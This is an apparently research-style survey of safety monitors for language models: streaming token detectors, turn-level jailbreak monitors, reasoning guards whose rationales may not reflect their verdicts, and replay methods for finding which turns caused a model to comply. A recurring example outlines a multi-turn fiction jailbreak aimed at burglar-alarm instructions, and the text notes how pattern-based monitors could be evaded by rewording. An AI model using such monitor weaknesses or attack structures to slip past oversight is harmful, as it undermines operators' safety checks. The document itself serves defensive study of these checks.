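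1. The team cuts the reply after its first token, then after its second, and so on. Each cut leaves a prefix.
2. Several language models write continuations of every prefix.
3. The standard version of Qwen3Guard classifies each completed reply. A prefix passes this test if at least 85% of its completions are unsafe or controversial. In pilot experiments, this threshold agreed well with human annotations.
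4. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
5. The first token at which both tests find the text unsafe becomes the boundary. That token and all later ones receive the reply's original label, while earlier tokens count as safe.

With ten continuations per prefix, a 300-token reply would need 3,000 continuations. The team pays this cost only when it prepares the training data.

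The fourth step is needed because a language model may continue harmless text in a harmful way. Suppose the models are given the burglar conversation up to the last reply, plus the first two sentences of that reply, which only describe the scene. If nine out of ten continuations give working alarm instructions, these sentences pass the 85% test. The judge then rejects them because nothing harmful has appeared yet, and the boundary moves to the third sentence.

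This step also removes information about causes. If rᵢ is the share of harmful continuations after token i, then rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ estimates how much that token raised the risk. Researchers could also compare the shares before and after a user's turn. Qwen3Guard's labels don't preserve these differences, and the judge is designed to exclude text that only makes harm likely. The continuations also come from several models, so they would not show what influenced one target model.

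The labels after the boundary don't show which words are responsible either. Once the alarm instructions begin, every token counts as unsafe, including commas and the word "the". Even a harmless closing sentence would count as unsafe.

### Accuracy and delay

The streaming version loses little accuracy compared with the standard one, which reads the complete text. The table shows average F1 on English benchmarks.

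| Model size | Prompts, standard | Prompts, streaming | Replies, standard | Replies, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4B | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8B | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

All of these averages are somewhat inflated because, for each benchmark, the team counted "controversial" as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the higher score. An operator would have to choose in advance.

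To test whether the detector raised its alarm in the right place, annotators marked the first sentence in which each reply became unsafe or controversial. The team used sentences because people often disagree about individual tokens. In nearly 86% of 813 replies, the first flagged token fell inside the marked sentence. This is the most direct evidence that a streaming detector can find where the problem starts, but the team had removed the replies on which annotators disagreed, and those were probably the hardest.

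Reasoning models write long, informal notes before they answer, and harmful content is harder to locate in those notes. The detector caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of 569 samples that included such notes.

### Reading the target's hidden states

Qwen3Guard runs a second language model beside the target model. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a small classifier to the target model itself. The classifier takes the model's last hidden state at each token and estimates whether the text is unsafe. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 milliseconds the model takes to produce a token.

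ShieldHead learns from WildGuard's training data, which have labels only for whole prompts and replies. At first, every token in an unsafe reply therefore has the label "unsafe", even words such as "are" and "the". During training, the method keeps a typical hidden state, called a prototype, for each class. It updates the prototypes with the tokens it classifies most confidently, then moves each token's label towards the prototype it resembles:

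new label = σ × old label + (1 − σ) × s

Here s measures how closely the token resembles the unsafe prototype compared with the safe one, from 0 to 1, and σ falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training. If "the" starts with a label of 1 and its s is 0.2, an early update lowers the label only to 0.984. A later update with σ at 0.5 would lower it from there to 0.59. The method can therefore learn that some words in a harmful reply are harmless without anyone marking them.

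Xuan and colleagues tested ShieldHead's token labels on only 30 prompt-reply pairs, half of them safe, and reported an F1 of 84.7 and an accuracy of 78.0%. Of the 2,694 tokens, 1,745 counted as unsafe. A program that labelled every token unsafe, and so located nothing, would score an F1 of 78.6 and an accuracy of 64.8%. ShieldHead's F1 is only about six points higher.

The test also rewards different behavior from what the training encourages. The annotators marked every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe, so these are onset labels, like Qwen3Guard's. If ShieldHead learned to label "the" as harmless in the middle of a dangerous instruction, the test would count that correct label as an error.

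ShieldHead scores text using the target's own hidden states, but it learns only which states accompany unsafe text. It doesn't test whether changing a state, or the user message that produced it, would change the reply, so its scores don't explain why the target complied.

Anthropic has tested a similar approach for production use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden states, with a window of 16 tokens. Another classifier supplies the training labels, which are probabilities for whole exchanges. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had sought information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers, including one based on Claude Haiku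 4.5. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so combining a probe with a classifier caught more attacks. These results don't measure where in an exchange the system places the harm.

Harm may have no natural starting token, as the grading instructions in the earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) illustrate. They compare an answer with a list of expected topics and require it to cover a minimum number of them. Suppose the minimum is five and an answer covers one topic per paragraph. By that standard, the answer becomes harmful in the fifth paragraph, although the first four contributed just as much.

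### Stopping after 18% of a reply

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a streaming content monitor meant to recognise a harmful reply as early as possible. They first tried two ways of labelling harmful words in its training data. One compared how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it, and the other had a strong language model pick the words. Neither gave reasonable labels when they checked them by hand.

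They settled on a simpler rule, in which a language model labels each sentence as harmful or benign. All content words in a harmful sentence, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, count as harmful, but words such as "of" and "the" do not. If the burglar's instructions included "the old man lifts the cover", the labels would mark "old", "man", "lifts" and "cover". The labels show that a sentence is harmful, but not which words make it harmful.

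During training, the monitor also scores the reply as a whole, and an extra loss links this score to the token scores:

L = −log(1 − c_reply + c_reply × c_max)

Here c_reply is the probability that the whole reply is harmful and c_max is the highest score of any token. If c_reply is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.1, the loss is 1.66. If one token scores 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The monitor therefore learns to give at least one token a high score whenever it gives the whole reply a high probability of being harmful.

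After training, the researchers discard the score for the whole reply. The monitor stops the target once it has flagged k tokens, a number the operator chooses. Raising k from 1 to 10 increases precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowers recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Unlike LEG's marks, these flags produce the verdict directly. But each token's score also depends on the user's prompt and everything written before it, so a flagged token shows where the evidence became sufficient, though that evidence may have come from earlier text.

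The monitor's largest version scored 97.5 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign replies. A classifier of the same size scored 92.8 on complete replies and 78.6 on unfinished ones. The two smaller versions of the monitor did about as well as the classifiers that read complete replies. On average, the monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens, and it stopped about half of them within the first 10%.

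Part of this speed may come from the prompt. Nearly 99% of the harmful replies in the dataset answer a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of the benign ones. A monitor that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt before reading any of it would have an F1 of about 80 for harmful replies. The test replies also come from the same dataset as the training replies, so the results may be worse on other data.

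A monitor can also stop a harmful reply early without identifying where the harm begins. In one example from Li, Sheng and colleagues, a reply explains that poaching is illegal, continues with "However", and then offers a step-by-step guide. They count the monitor's response to "However" as a success, and the word comes before any harmful instruction. This helps an operator cut the reply off in time, but an auditor who looked only at the flagged word would find nothing wrong with it.

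### Monitors that score turns

A turn-level monitor needs either labels for individual turns or some other way to connect them. Labeling can take a lot of work. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), human raters judged every prompt and reply in 2,177 dialogues for signs of an attack, assigned suspicious turns to one or more of 37 categories, and rated their severity from 0 to 10. The raters knew the attacker's objective from the beginning. A rater with that knowledge might mark the rule in the first turn of the burglar conversation as part of an attack, while a monitor given only that turn would have only advice on writing a novel to go on. Such a label records a turn's apparent purpose, and nobody has checked whether the target would have refused without that turn.

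TurnGate is a trained monitor that reads the conversation so far together with the target's proposed reply. Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, describe it as blocking at the earliest turn that enables harm. Li, Chen and colleagues, who built SpecGuard, describe this as the turn that completes a harmful capability. If a user obtains a dangerous procedure in three parts, one per answer, TurnGate should block at the third answer, although all three parts are necessary. Neither paper includes TurnGate in its main comparison, so they provide no evidence of how accurately it finds that turn.

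Guida and colleagues' system has a separate model check each turn for harmful intent, false claims of authority and gradual escalation before the target answers, and a fourth check examines the reply. On 50 attacks written by people, the system reduced the success rate from 74% to 14%, while Llama Guard 3 reduced it to 38%. The first three checks run before the target has written anything harmful, so a block at that stage points to the user turn that would have produced the harm. The escalation check skips the first turn because there is no earlier conversation to compare it with.

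SpecGuard gives more detail, listing for each alarm the turns, the rule that matched and the text that supports each fact. It uses 15 kinds of facts: two about the history, six about the user's message and seven about the reply. It extracts them with hand-written text patterns, so it needs no labelled turns, although its developers used existing conversations to write and check the patterns.

Li, Chen and colleagues report that SpecGuard achieved an F1 of 98.1 on a Chinese benchmark and 94.2 and 93.9 on two English ones. The best of the four open guards in their comparison scored between 65.2 and 75.9. SpecGuard wrongly flagged 2.8%, 10.7% and 3.6% of the negative conversations, more than most of those guards. The comparison favours SpecGuard because the other guards judged each turn separately. The scores are also remarkably high for fixed text patterns, and an attacker who knew the patterns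 could reword a request to avoid them.

Most of SpecGuard's alarms don't depend on a link between turns. Its four rules for single exchanges scored 97.5, 89.9 and 87.7 on their own. The six rules that connect neighbouring turns caught another 25, 172 and 184 attacks, about 1%, 9% and 12% of its total. For the other attacks it caught, one exchange was enough to raise the alarm, and the alarm could omit an earlier turn that influenced the target.

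The researchers also checked SpecGuard's explanations by replaying them. In 5,000 randomly generated sequences of facts, all 1,652 explanations reproduced the alarm they belonged to. This is strong evidence that an explanation shows why the rule matched, but the replays didn't test whether the text patterns extracted the right facts.

Researchers at the security company Zscaler built the hierarchical detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. The detector first encodes each turn separately, then uses attention to compare the turns and look up individual words in them. It outputs a single probability for the whole conversation. Each of its 98,626 training conversations has one label. The design includes a classifier for individual turns, but the researchers gave it no weight in training.

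On 14,038 test conversations, the detector had an F1 of 93.9 and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 of 86.9 and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When the researchers used a simple average in place of the part that compares turns, the share of attacks caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6%. The verdict therefore depends on relations between turns, but the output doesn't show which ones.

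The researchers looked for the cause in the attention weights, whose value as explanations is disputed. At some late turn positions, jailbreak conversations received up to 16 times as much attention as safe ones. But these figures are averages over 500 conversations of each kind, and may partly reflect length, since a conversation with eight turns has no twenty-first turn to attend to. The dataset would allow a better test because it includes conversations in which the researchers inserted a single malicious turn at a random late position. They could check whether attention peaks at that turn.

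The detector also discards text that a full explanation could need. It drops the last assistant reply before giving its verdict, which would remove the alarm instructions in the burglar conversation. It keeps only the latest 24 turns, so in a longer conversation it would lose a rule from the first message.

### The same conversation, two answers

Suppose a monitor scores each exchange of the burglar conversation after the target replies. Separately, a researcher tests each user turn with counterfactual replay, using ten runs per turn. When no turn is removed, nine of the ten final replies contain the alarm instructions. The numbers in the table are invented.

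| User turn | Monitor's score after the exchange | Harmful final replies without this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule for the burglar | 0.02 | 1 of 10 |
| 2. Description of the town | 0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| 3. Quarrel with a threat | 0.10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4. Question about the alarm | 0.97 | 0 of 10 |

The monitor flags the fourth exchange, and a token-level detector would flag the third sentence of that exchange's reply. Both correctly locate where the harmful content starts. The replay identifies the first and fourth turns as causes, because the instructions nearly always disappear when either is missing. The first turn affects the outcome almost as much as the fourth, but its score is no higher than that of the harmless description.

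Better training would not remove this difference. Suppose one in 50 users who set this rule later asks for real instructions, and the reply is then harmful 90% of the time. After the first turn, a monitor with perfect forecasts would put the chance of harm at 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. Blocking conversations at that point would stop about 55 harmless ones for every harmful one. This low score is correct because the user is still unlikely to ask for instructions in the fourth turn. The replay starts from a conversation in which the user did ask, and there the rule raises the chance of a harmful reply from 10% to 90%.

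SpecGuard would probably identify only the fourth exchange or miss the attack, because its longer links rely on the user stating the harmful objective, which this user never does.

### When the onset is enough

An operator who only wants to stop a harmful reply doesn't need to know whether the rule in the first turn or the question in the fourth did more to cause it. The detector has to raise its alarm before the user has read too much. Knowing where the harmful part starts is also enough to remove it from a stored reply, provided someone checks where it ends, since onset labels don't show that.

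The main practical problem is delay. If the operator shows each token immediately, the user may see the beginning of an instruction before the alarm. Holding the text back avoids this but makes the user wait. At the 48 milliseconds per token that Xuan and colleagues measured, a buffer of 30 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, would delay the reply by about 1.4 seconds, and a buffer of 128 tokens by about six seconds.

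Retrying the reply is harder because the text just before harm begins can already lead to harm in most continuations. Deleting recent text and continuing from the same conversation may therefore produce harm again. The Qwen team combined its streaming detector with CARE, which deletes recent text after an alarm and adds an intervention when the target model continues.

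## Do guards that write out their reasons say what moved them?

Some guards write an analysis along with the label. For the burglar conversation, such a guard could write that the rule in the first turn makes the old man answer accurately, and that the fourth turn uses this rule to get real instructions. Marked words and turn scores cannot show that connection. But a guard that reacted only to the threat against the nightwatchman could write the same analysis, so the analysis may describe the conversation correctly and still be wrong about why the guard flagged it.

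### Reasoning before the label, justification after it

ShieldLM, a detector from 2024, was an early guard of this kind. It labelled a model's replies, explained its labels in words and could apply a developer's own rules. Several newer guards write their reasoning before the label. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, describes the process with a formula that reduces to

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

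Here x is the text under review, r is the written reasoning and y is the label. The guard generates r from x, then generates y with access to both. The label can therefore depend on the reasoning, but the guard can also ignore the reasoning and base the label on the text alone.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that read a developer's written policy and the content to classify. They write out their reasoning, then return a decision in the format the developer requests. One sample output in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the label, the numbers of the relevant rules and a one-sentence rationale. The rationale comes after the label, so it cannot have influenced the label. The request for a rationale could have, because the guard reads the request before it starts to reason. OpenAI claims that such a request makes the reasoning more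 careful.

ARBITER writes two opposing arguments, which can cover the user's likely intent, and compares them. It uses up to 24 tokens for each argument and 40 for the comparison, then gives a label and quotes unsafe phrases. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that compares a prompt or reply with 25 categories of risk, such as defamation and malicious code, before giving a label. Neither guard's output format has a place for turn numbers. A developer could ask gpt-oss-safeguard for turn numbers, but the guard might still name a turn that had no effect on its label.

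### Training rewards agreement with the label

GuardReasoner's developers first trained it on about 127,000 examples, each with the correct labels and reasoning that GPT-4o wrote to support them. They then trained it to prefer reasoning that ends in the correct label, using hard examples that the guard sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Both stages reward reasoning that agrees with the correct label, without checking whether that reasoning describes what led the guard to its answer.

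ConsisGuard's training has the same weakness. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, is given each example with its correct label and writes an analysis that leads to that label. A guard trained on these analyses could learn to write good justifications for labels it reached in some other way.

OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI did not directly reward or penalise the wording of gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, which avoids teaching the guard to write whatever looks convincing. But OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the guard received. An auditor would therefore have to check every rule the guard cites against the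 original policy.

### The same model without the reasoning

Na tested whether reasoning makes guards more accurate by training models on GuardReasoner's examples with and without the written reasoning. The table shows the average F1 on three tasks: recognising harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. The tests used 13 datasets, and each score is the mean of three training runs.

| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
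|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

LeanGuard is an encoder, like LEG, and returns its labels after one pass over the text. It did at least as well as the published one- and three-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner, which scored 82.05 and 82.50 and are about three and eight times its size. The study did not include the eight-billion-parameter version.

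LeanGuard also differs from GuardReasoner in its architecture and earlier training, so the Llama row is better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, and it shows practically no difference. On T5, reasoning lowered the score by seven points, but Na treats this only as supporting evidence because such models may have particular trouble generating verdicts as text.

Training took the Llama models through the data once and updated only a small share of their weights. Reasoning might help more after longer training. The published one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which was trained for longer, scored 0.63 points higher than the label-only Llama. The paper extends its conclusion to three-billion-parameter models, but it reports no pair of that size that differs only in reasoning.

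LeanGuard had a larger advantage when false alarms had to be rare. When each guard's threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank the inputs poorly. LeanGuard also kept an F1 of 80.56 after 30% of its training labels were corrupted. That test didn't include a reasoning guard, so it doesn't show which kind of guard tolerates wrong labels better.

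Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation, counting a full pass over the input for every token of reasoning. Most systems reuse earlier results, so the real difference in computation is probably much smaller, but the reasoning guard still has to write its tokens one after another.

### When does the guard settle on a verdict?

A guard can be equally accurate on these tests without reasoning, but a guard trained to reason may still use what it writes. Na ran two experiments to test whether it does.

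Na trained a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the guard's hidden state into a confidence from 0 to 1 that the input is harmful. Na trained it on hidden states from the point where the guard gives its verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's confidence was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the guard had settled the verdict before writing the reasoning, which only restated it.

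This is suggestive, but the guard may not have based its decision on the information the probe detects. The guard has already processed the whole input when the reasoning starts, so its hidden states will reflect an alarming topic whether or not it has settled on a label. If 0.67 is an average over many inputs, large changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. A stronger test would check, for each input, whether the early probe reading predicts the final label even when the reasoning supports the opposite one.

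In the other experiment, the guard wrote its reasoning several times for the same input, and Na took the majority verdict. This changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. We would expect so few changes if the verdict was fixed before the guard wrote a justification, but also if the reasoning produced the verdict and usually reached the same conclusion. Similarly, a student who works out 17 times 24 on paper twice should get 408 both times, because the same steps lead to the same answer.

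Na also argues that the reasoning can correct a wrong first impression at most about 5% of the time. The experiment does not show this, because it compared pieces of reasoning with each other, not with a verdict given without reasoning. Even if reasoning changed only 5 of 100 verdicts, those changes could correct a third of the errors if 15 of the first impressions were wrong.

### Are the benchmarks too easy?

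Na also suggests that the accuracy results may arise because current benchmarks are not hard enough to reward reasoning. Several results fit this explanation. A single number computed from the encoder's hidden state ranks a random harmful input above a random harmless one 92.6% of the time. A label-only encoder trained on a quarter of the data still reached an F1 of 81.43. Reading at most 512 tokens was enough to match the one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner.

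The multi-turn conversations in Kim's experiments averaged more than six times that length. LeanGuard's results therefore provide little evidence about attacks in which a rule from the first turn takes effect much later. Na expects reasoning to help most when a policy takes several steps to apply or combines several rules.

One of OpenAI's internal tests comes closer to that. A guard receives several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if every label is right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 32.5% for the model OpenAI developed the guard from. All three models reason before they answer, so the scores don't measure how much the reasoning contributes.

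ARBITER's results are mixed. With an ordinary training loss, Islam and colleagues found that adding reasoning lowered the F1 of the verdict in 17 of 18 comparisons. They blame the way this loss averages over all output tokens, which makes the label one token among roughly a hundred. They replaced it with

L = 1.0 L_label + 1.0 L_phrases + 0.5 L_winner + 0.1 L_reasoning + 0.1 L_format + 0.2 L_alignment

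Each of the first five terms is an average over one part of the output, so a long argument no longer outweighs the label. "Winner" is the word "safe" or "unsafe", which the guard writes after comparing the arguments. The last term encourages the comparison to resemble the argument for the correct label and, for unsafe prompts, also the list of quoted phrases.

With this loss, ARBITER's verdicts beat those of the guard without reasoning in eight of nine comparisons. But that guard was trained with the ordinary loss. The new loss would have given its label more weight too, so some or all of the gain may come from the loss rather than the reasoning.

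### Reasoning that contradicts the label

A guard's written reasoning does not always determine its label. Wang, Chu and colleagues describe guards that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, and others that label a request unsafe after an analysis that gives no reason to block it.

Two annotators found similar cases in a sample of 200 ARBITER outputs. The written comparison of the two arguments agreed with the final label in only about 85% of them. In some of the others, the comparison may have reached the 40-token limit before coming to a conclusion. The comparison favoured the correct label in about 80% of cases, while about 86% of the final labels in such a sample would be correct, judging by ARBITER's error rates on the full test set. ARBITER therefore probably bases the label partly on information that its written comparison leaves out.

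Wang, Chu and colleagues try to close this gap when training ConsisGuard. They keep a training example only if a language model judges that its reasoning applies the policy correctly and leads to the label. They also find that the attention heads that most affect the reasoning overlap only partly with those that most affect the label, which fits the idea that a guard can compute its label somewhat separately from its reasoning. Further training then pushes the activity of both sets of heads towards the pattern found in consistent examples.

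On prompts, this raised the average consistency score of a seven-billion-parameter model from 8.39 to 9.36 out of 10. An ordinary form of preference training reached 9.65 but had a lower F1 (80.69 compared with 81.58). Replies showed the same pattern, so the most consistent reasoning did not come with the most accurate verdicts. The consistency score also cannot detect a justification that the guard made up to fit its label, because a made-up justification that fits well would get a perfect score.

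Other guards do not write out their reasoning in normal use. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains a guard, LR-Guard, on written rationales and then compresses them into steps in its hidden states. An annotator checked whether the reconstructed reasoning kept the meaning of what a teacher model had written for the same examples. A close match shows that LR-Guard has learned the teacher's arguments, which may differ from what produced its own label.

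### Changing the reasoning and reading the label again

A more direct test is to change the guard's reasoning while keeping the conversation the same. A researcher could delete the reasoning, cut it short or replace it with an argument for the opposite label, then let the guard finish. Suppose a guard has flagged the burglar conversation, and the researcher inserts an argument that the conversation is ordinary fiction. If the label changes to "safe", the reasoning can influence the label. If the label stays "unsafe" whatever the researcher inserts, the reasoning probably has little effect.

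Guards are rarely tested this way. Islam and colleagues, who note that developers of reasoning guards generally don't check whether their explanations are faithful, tested ARBITER by deleting the phrases it had quoted from correctly flagged prompts and running it again. The average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. As with LEG's masking test, they didn't compare this with deleting other words, and some of the shortened prompts may no longer have been harmful. ARBITER also wrote new reasoning for each shortened prompt, so the test doesn't show whether its reasoning affected the label.

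*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a related experiment on AI agents that receive written predictions of what their actions will lead to. When the researchers replaced these predictions with irrelevant text, one agent's safety score rose by 3.46 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.49. When they completely reversed the predictions, it scored 90.1 for safety but only 13.7 for task completion. An agent can avoid unsafe actions by getting little done, so a good safety score does not show that it understood the predictions. The predictions came from outside the agent, and a guard may treat its own reasoning differently.

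A guard's written reasoning can omit what triggered it, even when the label depends on that reasoning. In the burglar conversation, the threat might cause the guard to check for a crime, write an analysis of the alarm instructions, and return "unsafe". Changing the analysis would change the label, but the analysis never mentions the threat. To detect the threat's influence, a researcher would have to remove it from the conversation and have the guard write its reasoning again.

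The guard's analysis may also make a claim about the target model, such as that it complied because of the rule in the first turn. The guard has only read the transcript, so this claim is a guess, and only counterfactual replay can test it.

### Reasons that an auditor can check

Written reasons can be useful even if they did not produce the verdict. An auditor can find the rule in the first turn, see how the fourth turn uses it and decide whether the policy forbids the result. If the guard's argument holds, the block was justified, whatever triggered it. But the same argument could keep a developer from seeing that the guard relied on the threat.

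Guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard can also apply a rule that did not exist when they were trained. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and use it the same day, without collecting labelled examples. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than these guards, and that reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computation.

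In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI saves compute by using small classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner reviews. Na suggests running a label-only guard on everything and generating a rationale only when someone requests an audit. That rationale could help the auditor judge the block, but a developer would still have to test the label-only guard to find out which words or turns it had responded to.

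## How can the turns behind a multi-turn failure be found?

Counterfactual replay can show which turns led a target model to comply, but it requires running the target again for each turn tested. Subramanian and colleagues used replay to label a collection of conversations, MTAG-Bench, and then trained a model, MTAG-Probe, to predict those labels from the transcript alone. MTAG-Probe is separate from Llama Guard and other existing guards, and it predicts which turns led the target model to comply, so a turn it marks may not be the one that made a guard return "unsafe".

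### Conversations with harmless twins

MTAG-Bench has 4,167 conversations. Its main part has 1,217 attacks and 1,217 harmless conversations, averaging nearly nine user turns each. Another 1,146 conversations are used only to train MTAG-Probe to recognise unsafe conversations, and 587 especially difficult harmless ones serve as an extra test.

The conversations in the main part were generated in two ways. For 1,032 of them, Qwen2.5 models wrote the user's messages and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered. In the attacks among these, the attacking model saw each answer before it wrote the next message, so it could change its approach after a refusal. For the other 1,402, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote all the user's messages in advance, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered them.

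Each attack has a harmless twin based on the same scenario. A twin of the burglar conversation might keep the novel, the apprentice and the old man, but end with a question about why the old man regrets his career. A detector that had only learned to flag conversations about burglars would flag both.

*SafeDream* (2026), a study of early jailbreak detection, matches conversations more loosely. GPT-4o writes a harmless conversation on the topic of an attack's first message. The paper claims that the two classes then differ only in how the conversations develop, but GPT-4o's writing style may also differ from the attacker's, and a detector could learn that difference instead. MTAG-Bench reduces this risk because the same family of models writes both the harmful conversation and its harmless twin.

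The twins make vocabulary a poor guide to whether a conversation is unsafe. Subramanian and colleagues built SurfaceRisk, a list of 113 risky words, 27 word stems and 41 phrases. At its most sensitive setting, the list matched something in 59.3% of unsafe test conversations and 50.0% of harmless ones.

### Labels from replay

A judge model gives the target's replies an unsafe score from 0 to 1. Starting from the first clearly unsafe reply, the researchers pick up to four user turns to test, some close to that reply and some earlier ones that may have contributed. They replace a whole turn with a neutral question such as "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?", or a passage within a turn with a phrase such as "the general topic being discussed". The other user messages stay the same, the target writes its later replies again, and the judge scores the result. The label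 depends on

Δ = unsafe score before − unsafe score after

A turn or passage counts as strong evidence if Δ is at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if Δ is at least 0.25 but below 0.40. The researchers also replace passages they expect to be irrelevant, and keep these as negative examples if the score changes by less than 0.15.

Suppose the burglar conversation has an unsafe score of 0.90. The scores after each replacement in this table are invented.

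| Replaced text | Score after replay | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, the whole message with the rule | 0.15 | 0.75 | Strong |
| "Completely and accurately" in turn 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Weak |
| The threat in turn 3, as a control | 0.85 | 0.05 | Negative |
| Turn 4, the question about the alarm | 0.05 | 0.85 | Strong |

The rule and the question count as evidence and the threat does not, even though the guard in this example reacted to the threat.

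The label for turn 4 is unsurprising, because the replacement removes the request for alarm instructions. The label for turn 1 is more informative but harder to interpret. Its replacement, a request for a summary, makes no sense as an opening message and leaves out the novel. The target's later replies could change because the story is missing rather than because the rule is. Replacing only the rule would separate these explanations, which is a good reason to test passages as well as turns.

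The two strong effects also add up to 1.60, far more than the original score of 0.90, so they cannot be shares of responsibility. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows the same double counting in an artificial failure that needs two wrong steps. Testing one step at a time made each look almost fully responsible, while Shapley values, which divide the blame between the steps, gave them 0.44 and 0.45. Double counting does little harm in MTAG-Bench because the aim there is to mark every turn that mattered, not to divide the blame.

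Repeated causes are a bigger problem, because a rule that the user states in two turns would get no label in either. About a third of the attacks in MTAG-Bench have no turn with confirmed evidence. Some of these attacks may contain such repetition, but others may not be failures. Two human annotators both confirmed the unsafe outcome in only 41.9% of the test conversations where replacing passages had produced no supported evidence.

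The test can need twelve replays per conversation: four for turns, six for passages and two for controls. This helps explain why MTAG-Bench includes confirmed turn evidence for only 824 conversations.

### Would the same replay give the same answer twice?

A target model may answer differently when the same conversation is run again. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely token each time, does not fully prevent this. Shah explains that hosted models process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic.

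In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this instability on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming. They replaced one assistant reply at a time and replayed the rest of the conversation at temperature 0. For 60 conversations, they took the replacement with the largest effect and ran it twice more. The score moved in the same direction, or stayed unchanged, in all three runs for only 43 of the 60 (71.7%). Smaller effects might be even less stable.

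Subramanian and colleagues avoid much of this noise. They run the target with settings that keep batching from affecting its output, and discard any test in which a fresh run of the unaltered conversation doesn't exactly reproduce the original. A change in the outcome therefore comes from the replaced text. But each test follows only one possible continuation, and a target used with random sampling might comply in some runs and refuse in others.

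Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use repeated runs for a related problem, finding the decisive mistake of an AI agent that failed a task. They replace one of the agent's actions and let it continue five times. They then do the same with the original action, as a placebo, and calculate

effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the change and in one of five with its original action, the effect is 60 percentage points. Without the placebo runs, which repeat the original action, it would look like 80. For a jailbreak, the effect would be the share of harmful replies with the original turn minus the share with the neutral one. Repeated runs would also show how reliably a turn leads to harm, but they would take several times as much compute.

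### A model that predicts the labels

MTAG-Probe reads a finished conversation, including the target's replies. An encoder, ModernBERT-large, processes each turn separately and condenses it into one list of numbers. MTAG-Probe then adds information about the turn's position and speaker. At this stage, the first turn of the burglar conversation looks like any other request for help with a novel.

A small network with two attention layers then compares the turns with each other and produces a new list cₜ for each turn t. This list can reflect what happened elsewhere in the conversation. For example, the first turn's list can now reflect that the fourth turn calls on the rule and that the target answers with instructions.

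Three separate output layers, or heads, use these lists. One combines all of them into a verdict on the conversation. The other two score turns and tokens:

turn score = h(cₜ)

token score = g(A xₜᵢ + B cₜ)

Here xₜᵢ is the encoder's hidden state for token i in turn t, A and B are learned matrices, and h and g are small networks. The same word can therefore score high in one conversation and low in another.

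Like LEG, MTAG-Probe does not compute its verdict from the marks, so the marks can differ from what produced the verdict. It also does not compute turn scores by summing token scores, so it could give the first turn a high score without marking any word in it.

The training loss is

L = L_detection + α(L_turn + L_token)

For the first five passes through the training data, α is 0, so the model learns only to recognise unsafe conversations. Over the next five passes, α rises from 0.25 to 1. In the turn and token losses, strong evidence has a weight of 1, weak evidence has a weight of 0.7, and untested text is left out. The researchers kept the version from the eighth pass, when locating evidence still counted for less than detection, because it ranked evidence best on separate development data.

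### Asking a language model instead

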